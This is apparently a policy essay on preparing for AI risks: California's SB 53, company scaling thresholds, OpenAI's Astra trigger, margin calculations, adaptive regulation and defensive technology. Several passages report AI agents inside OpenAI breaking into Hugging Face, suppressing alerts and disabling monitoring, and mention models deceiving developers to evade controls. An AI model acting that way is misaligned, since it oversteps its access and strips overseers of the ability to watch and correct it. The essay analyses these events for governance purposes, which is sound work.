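People who favour learning from use can find a lot of support here. The worst known attack by AI agents was survivable, and within five months it led to an independent investigation, better safeguards, a lawsuit and several serious bills. The same skills that make AI dangerous in attackers' hands helped researchers find the PHP flaws first. Early rules would probably have missed important points, since few lawmakers would have thought to regulate message boards shared by agents inside a closed test.

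But the break-in was survivable partly by luck. The agents seem to have been looking for information about their test. For several days, OpenAI's staff could not have stopped them from doing something worse, and no guardrail limited the damage. This makes the event more like Arkhipov's refusal to fire than like an air crash that yields safety lessons, as the designers of the safety system intended.

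The response also looks small compared with the pace of change. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown nearly fivefold in the eight months after a model first beat AISI's weakly defended network. Congress passed none of the three proposals in that time. Most of the changes that were made were voluntary, so a company can drop them when a competitor gets ahead, and Anthropic's delay does not bind anyone else.

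Which view is right depends heavily on how fast AI is improving. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, most of even a SAFE AI Act passed in January would take effect too late to affect the first fully automated AI research. If Naam is right that real work lags at least 18 months behind the chart, the Act might take effect in time. Waiting for this dispute to be settled would be unwise, because the clearest evidence for the faster forecast would be the arrival of the systems the law is meant to control. The least burdensome way to allow for both possibilities would be to shorten the 18-month delay before the Act takes effect, at least for measures that do little harm if progress turns out to be slow, such as placing evaluators in companies.

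### Effects that no security log records

The break-in and the PHP flaws were direct harms or threats of them. Each had a date, a likely victim and computer records for investigators to study. They provide very little evidence about whether people would notice AI's higher-order effects on work, power and institutions. A government that deals well with hacking could still miss those effects.

By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues found that AI had been adopted faster than the personal computer. That weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change, though the number of users does not measure how much work or judgement they hand over. Qiao and colleagues think that effects on employment and education are building up gradually. Where there is more time to intervene, they recommend steady monitoring and early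 adjustment. This is sensible if somebody knows what to monitor. A firm that stops hiring trainees because AI does their work causes no incident, and the shortage of experienced staff may appear only ten years later, when its cause is hard to identify.

These events also cannot show whether AI companies are gaining too much power. METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. California's ability to sue OpenAI suggests that governments still have some control. But a lawsuit requires an injury a court can recognise, and a gradual shift of influence from officials to companies may never produce one.

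Better cyber defence could add to that shift. An organisation that has to fix flaws within hours will be tempted to let AI find them, then write and install the fixes, and each organisation that does so will probably be safer. If most organisations come to rely on a few companies' models for this, a government that later restricted those models for some other reason would leave its hospitals, banks and power stations exposed to attack.

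## Policies that prepare without fixing the rules in advance

A government can let a technology that may be harmless go ahead while it works on the four conditions for early warning: a timely sign, recognition, action and a working remedy. It does not have to choose between banning the technology and waiting for a disaster. California's law on advanced AI is mostly meant to produce signs and get somebody to recognise them.

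### Disclosure and incident reports

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and let the state sue those who failed. Dean Ball opposed it, partly because developers would hesitate to release a model openly if they might be liable for what others did with it. The governor vetoed the bill and asked for the advice that became the California report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating" policies, such as disclosure rules and legal protection for outsiders who test models. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace a metric such as computing power altogether if it no longer reflected the danger.

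SB 53, which became law in September 2025, follows much of this advice. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year, and publish a report on each frontier model before releasing it. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) adds that large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. This requirement is sensible because the attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI. The law also protects whistleblowers, and McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

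Ball supported SB 53 and praised its drafters for their restraint, which is consistent with his opposition to SB 1047. Under SB 1047, courts would have had to decide what careful AI development looks like before anybody knew much about it, and their decisions might have been hard to change. SB 53 lets developers choose most of their own safeguards but requires them to disclose what they chose. If disclosure turns out to be useless, the state will have imposed little more than a paperwork requirement.

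The weak point is the definition of an incident. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the qualifying incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One entry covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only under that entry, and a company's lawyers could dispute whether it did. By contrast, aviation's confidential reporting system collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody.

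From 2027, California's emergency office will publish anonymised totals once a year. These reports would be too slow and too vague to pass on a warning like the one airlines failed to share before the 1974 crash near Washington.

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to judge its record. When California sued OpenAI over the break-in, it called the company's conduct a public nuisance and asked the court to take away any resulting profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Public nuisance law is much older than AI, and a law that broad can reach harms that no drafter listed, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

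Giving outsiders access to a company can produce evidence that it would not volunteer. Anthropic has begun letting evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making such access a legal requirement. This access should help people recognise a danger sooner, but evaluators can't make a company act on what they find unless a regulator or the public supports them.

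### Promises tied to thresholds

If-then commitments are meant to settle beforehand what action will be taken if a given condition is met. Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can trace a plausible path from an AI ability to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to repair. By these criteria, it tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level OpenAI must halt development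 until it has specified good enough safeguards.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends publishing such commitments while they are still rough. He argues that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so companies should release a first attempt and improve it, as they do with their products. Karnofsky is not a neutral observer, since he is married to Anthropic's president and later led the rewrite of the company's policy. But his argument is reasonable, because the realistic alternative in 2024 was no commitments.

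In May 2025, Anthropic kept an important promise by turning on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold for them. The same month, it amended the matching security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The company argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause for that situation, and that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. But Anthropic turned its promise to protect against theft by foreign governments into a recommendation for the whole industry.

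Anthropic (2026) also found thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer say the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial could have given stronger evidence, but by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

Another threshold concerned a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February, the company judged that its latest model fell short, but admitted that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that the model had reached the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, AI progress at twice the 2018–2024 rate. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace may already be close to the new threshold, depending on how comparable the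 baselines are, but even this careful outside study produced too wide a range to show whether the company had crossed it.

The company that checks whether it has crossed a threshold also bears the consequences if it has, which gives it a reason to decide that it hasn't. Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it delayed its next training run anyway. So a company can hold back without having promised to, but rivals and governments can't plan on it doing so.

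Companies must also decide in advance which dangers their thresholds cover, and they can choose badly. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's February rewrite removed the old policy's references to hacking, which had been under assessment but was never a formal category. In April, an Anthropic model became the first to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. OpenAI did track hacking but failed to watch for it in the right place. It acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

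### From sign to remedy: the Astra trigger

OpenAI then provided the best-documented example of a trigger so far. The company had some notice before it first treated a released model as High in February 2026. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the models' score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and that OpenAI said in December it would plan as if each new model might reach the High level.

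On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the first measures, which included isolating test environments, monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and pausing any work on the model that did not meet the new security rules. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

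That was quick, partly because the July break-in had already led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks and rebuild its defences. The new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But the framework had left the Critical safeguards unspecified, so OpenAI wrote the standard after the trigger went off and then judged its own compliance. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

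If an ability keeps growing while people respond, the trigger has to sit below the level that is actually dangerous. A model might cross the trigger just after one test, so nobody would notice until the next. If *i* is the time between tests, *r* the time needed to put the remedy in place and *d* the doubling time, the safe margin is

2^((*i* + *r*)/*d*)

With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger must be lower than the dangerous level by these factors:

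| Time between tests | Remedy takes 25 days | Remedy takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 | 39 |
| 3 months | 2.1 | 57 |
| 6 months | 3.7 | 102 |

The right-hand column uses the delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 27 hours. If tests run every six months and the remedy takes 18 months, the trigger would have to be a task of about 16 minutes, so it would go off two years early and look like a false alarm. Testing monthly would shrink the margin between the trigger and the danger level by a factor of 2.6, while cutting the remedy time from 18 months to 25 days would shrink it by a factor of 27. Having the remedy ready is therefore much more useful than testing more often.

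These margins are probably too small. A time horizon measures danger only indirectly, and the margins would have to be increased to allow for ErnestScribbler's possible measurement error of 2.3 times. Hacking ability can also jump, as the rise from 27% to 76% in three months suggests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin as models grew, but in 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not predict abilities well enough to establish one. It also lengthened the time between tests from three months to six, because rushed tests were less reliable.

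### Rules with planned reviews

*Adaptive regulation* means writing a rule with a schedule for reviewing it and a procedure for changing it. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has described regulation as a technology that people invent to manage their other technologies. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) builds on this idea. Like a new machine, a new rule has benefits and side effects that its makers do not fully understand, so they should expect to improve it after trying it. The paper recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, since regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing.

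Planned reviews mainly help with the third condition. They require somebody to look at the evidence on a fixed date and let them act without winning a new political fight. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs, for example, required regular scientific assessments and let governments tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. The rules on recombinant DNA, by contrast, loosened as the evidence improved.

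A schedule does not guarantee a review, however. Since 1977, American law has required the government to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The limit on lead in the air, set in 1978, did not change until 2008, when regulators cut it by 90% after campaigners sued and a court ordered them to finish the review.

Karnofsky doubts that governments can revise rules as freely as companies do, because each change to a law reopens the political bargain behind it. Creating an agency to make the changes is also hard to undo. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, reached its ninth version, numbered 3.4, in July 2026. But companies can also easily weaken their policies, as the February changes showed. SB 53 is somewhere in between. An analysis for the California State Assembly says the state's technology department may advise lawmakers on which companies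 the law should cover as AI changes, but the legislature would still have to act.

Reviews are least useful against rare catastrophes. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a technology has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. Five years without a disaster would lower the probability that the higher estimate is correct only from 50% to 49%, and if a disaster did happen, there might be no next review. The 2026 paper acknowledges that extreme risks need separate treatment and recommends specifying the worst outcomes and planning for scenarios in which they happen. This is better than waiting for data, but it covers only the disasters that planners imagine.

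### Keeping choices easy to reverse

Following Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable technologies takes less imagination. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he identified features that make a technology hard to correct, such as large units, long construction times and a need for special infrastructure. An electricity company that finds a fault in its first hundred solar panels can buy different ones, but one that finds a design flaw eight years into building a nuclear reactor has a strong reason to persuade itself that the flaw is minor.

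Choosing the correctable option delays the point of no return, which leaves more time for a warning sign to appear and for a remedy to work, though the choice doesn't itself produce any warning. For example, a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it later, but not after publishing the weights.

Staged deployment applies the same idea to one product. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watched for misuse between releases, and found no strong evidence of any. With Astra, it planned to give advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first and then to a wider group of defenders. Like a trial in one city, this can reveal some flaws early but will miss harms that develop slowly or appear only when nearly everyone uses the product.

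Being able to switch a system off is also of little use if people can no longer manage without it. If a hospital lets AI read all its scans and stops training radiologists, it can still switch the AI off, but it will eventually have too few people to read the scans. The hospital could keep people reading a tenth of the scans unaided, which would preserve the skill and show whether the AI was getting worse. It would have to pay for this every year and would see no benefit in most years, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to stop. This is a practical version of Croy's question about how much correctability is worth.

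### Building defences first

People can speed up whatever protects against a dangerous technology instead of slowing the technology itself, an approach Bostrom called *differential technology development*. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the dangerous thing, from defences, which leave it unchanged, and substitutes, which replace it. Examples of the three are, in order, locks that make nuclear weapons harder to misuse, seat belts that protect people in a crash, and the replacements for CFCs.

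Sandberg prefers this approach partly because bans have a mixed history. A few have worked in advance. In 1995, for example, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before anyone had used one in battle. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it, but Sandberg finds none that was completely effective.

The case for speeding up protection is also stronger when many groups act independently, because only one of them has to act. Suppose it would be a mistake to release a technology, and each of ten independent groups has a 10% chance of misjudging this. The chance that at least one releases it is 65%. Similarly, if each of ten independent funders has only a 20% chance of backing a useful defence, the chance that at least one does is 89%.

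Solar power is an encouraging precedent. Its price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings would reduce it to 11% of its starting level. The new encryption standards that Ball supports as a defence against future quantum computers are another. Such defences mostly provide the fourth condition, a working remedy, but people may not use it properly. The American military resented the locks added to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and by one account may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

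Sandberg expects the method to work best when a protective technology acts directly on a known problem, and less well with higher-order effects or general-purpose technologies. People may not know which side a discovery will help. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on how surfaces reflect radar waves because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used it to build stealth aircraft.

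General preparation does not depend on guessing a technology's effects, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives practical examples. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote it in 2025, British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models, although the public could. They proposed changing purchasing and secrecy rules early and training staff before a crisis. They also wanted AI tools that check facts and make forecasts. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

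These measures would mainly help with recognition and action, but there is little evidence of how well they work, because hardly any government has tried them at scale. Officials who rely on AI for advice may also be the last to notice when the AI itself has gone wrong.

### What helps when nobody can name the harm

Suppose AI has an effect as unexpected as the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer. Capability thresholds would not catch it, because nobody would have written a test for it, and there would be no specific defence against it. An incident law would help only if its definitions were loose enough to include something that just seemed odd. Reversibility would still help, because a fallback does not depend on knowing in advance what will go wrong.

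A trigger can also depend on a technology's scale instead of its danger. Bommasani and colleagues mention thresholds based on the number of users. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreements on space resources that would take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. A government could promise an open-ended study of any technology once a tenth of workers, or half of all hospitals, depend on it. Such a rule might have led to a study of CFCs well before 1974. The reviewers probably would not have thought of ozone, but they might have asked where the gas was going, the question that led Molina and Rowland to find that CFCs threatened the ozone layer.

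Social effects are harder to track than a gas. Sandberg observes that when a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, people can see what it does by comparing places. Governments could stagger a technology's introduction to allow such comparisons. An education ministry might give AI tutors to half its schools, chosen at random, two years before the rest, and keep broad records on all the pupils. It could then look for differences that nobody had thought to worry about, such as in friendships or in how many pupils want to become teachers. The comparison would end when the remaining schools got their tutors, and it would miss anything that changed in both groups at once, such as what employers expect school leavers to know.
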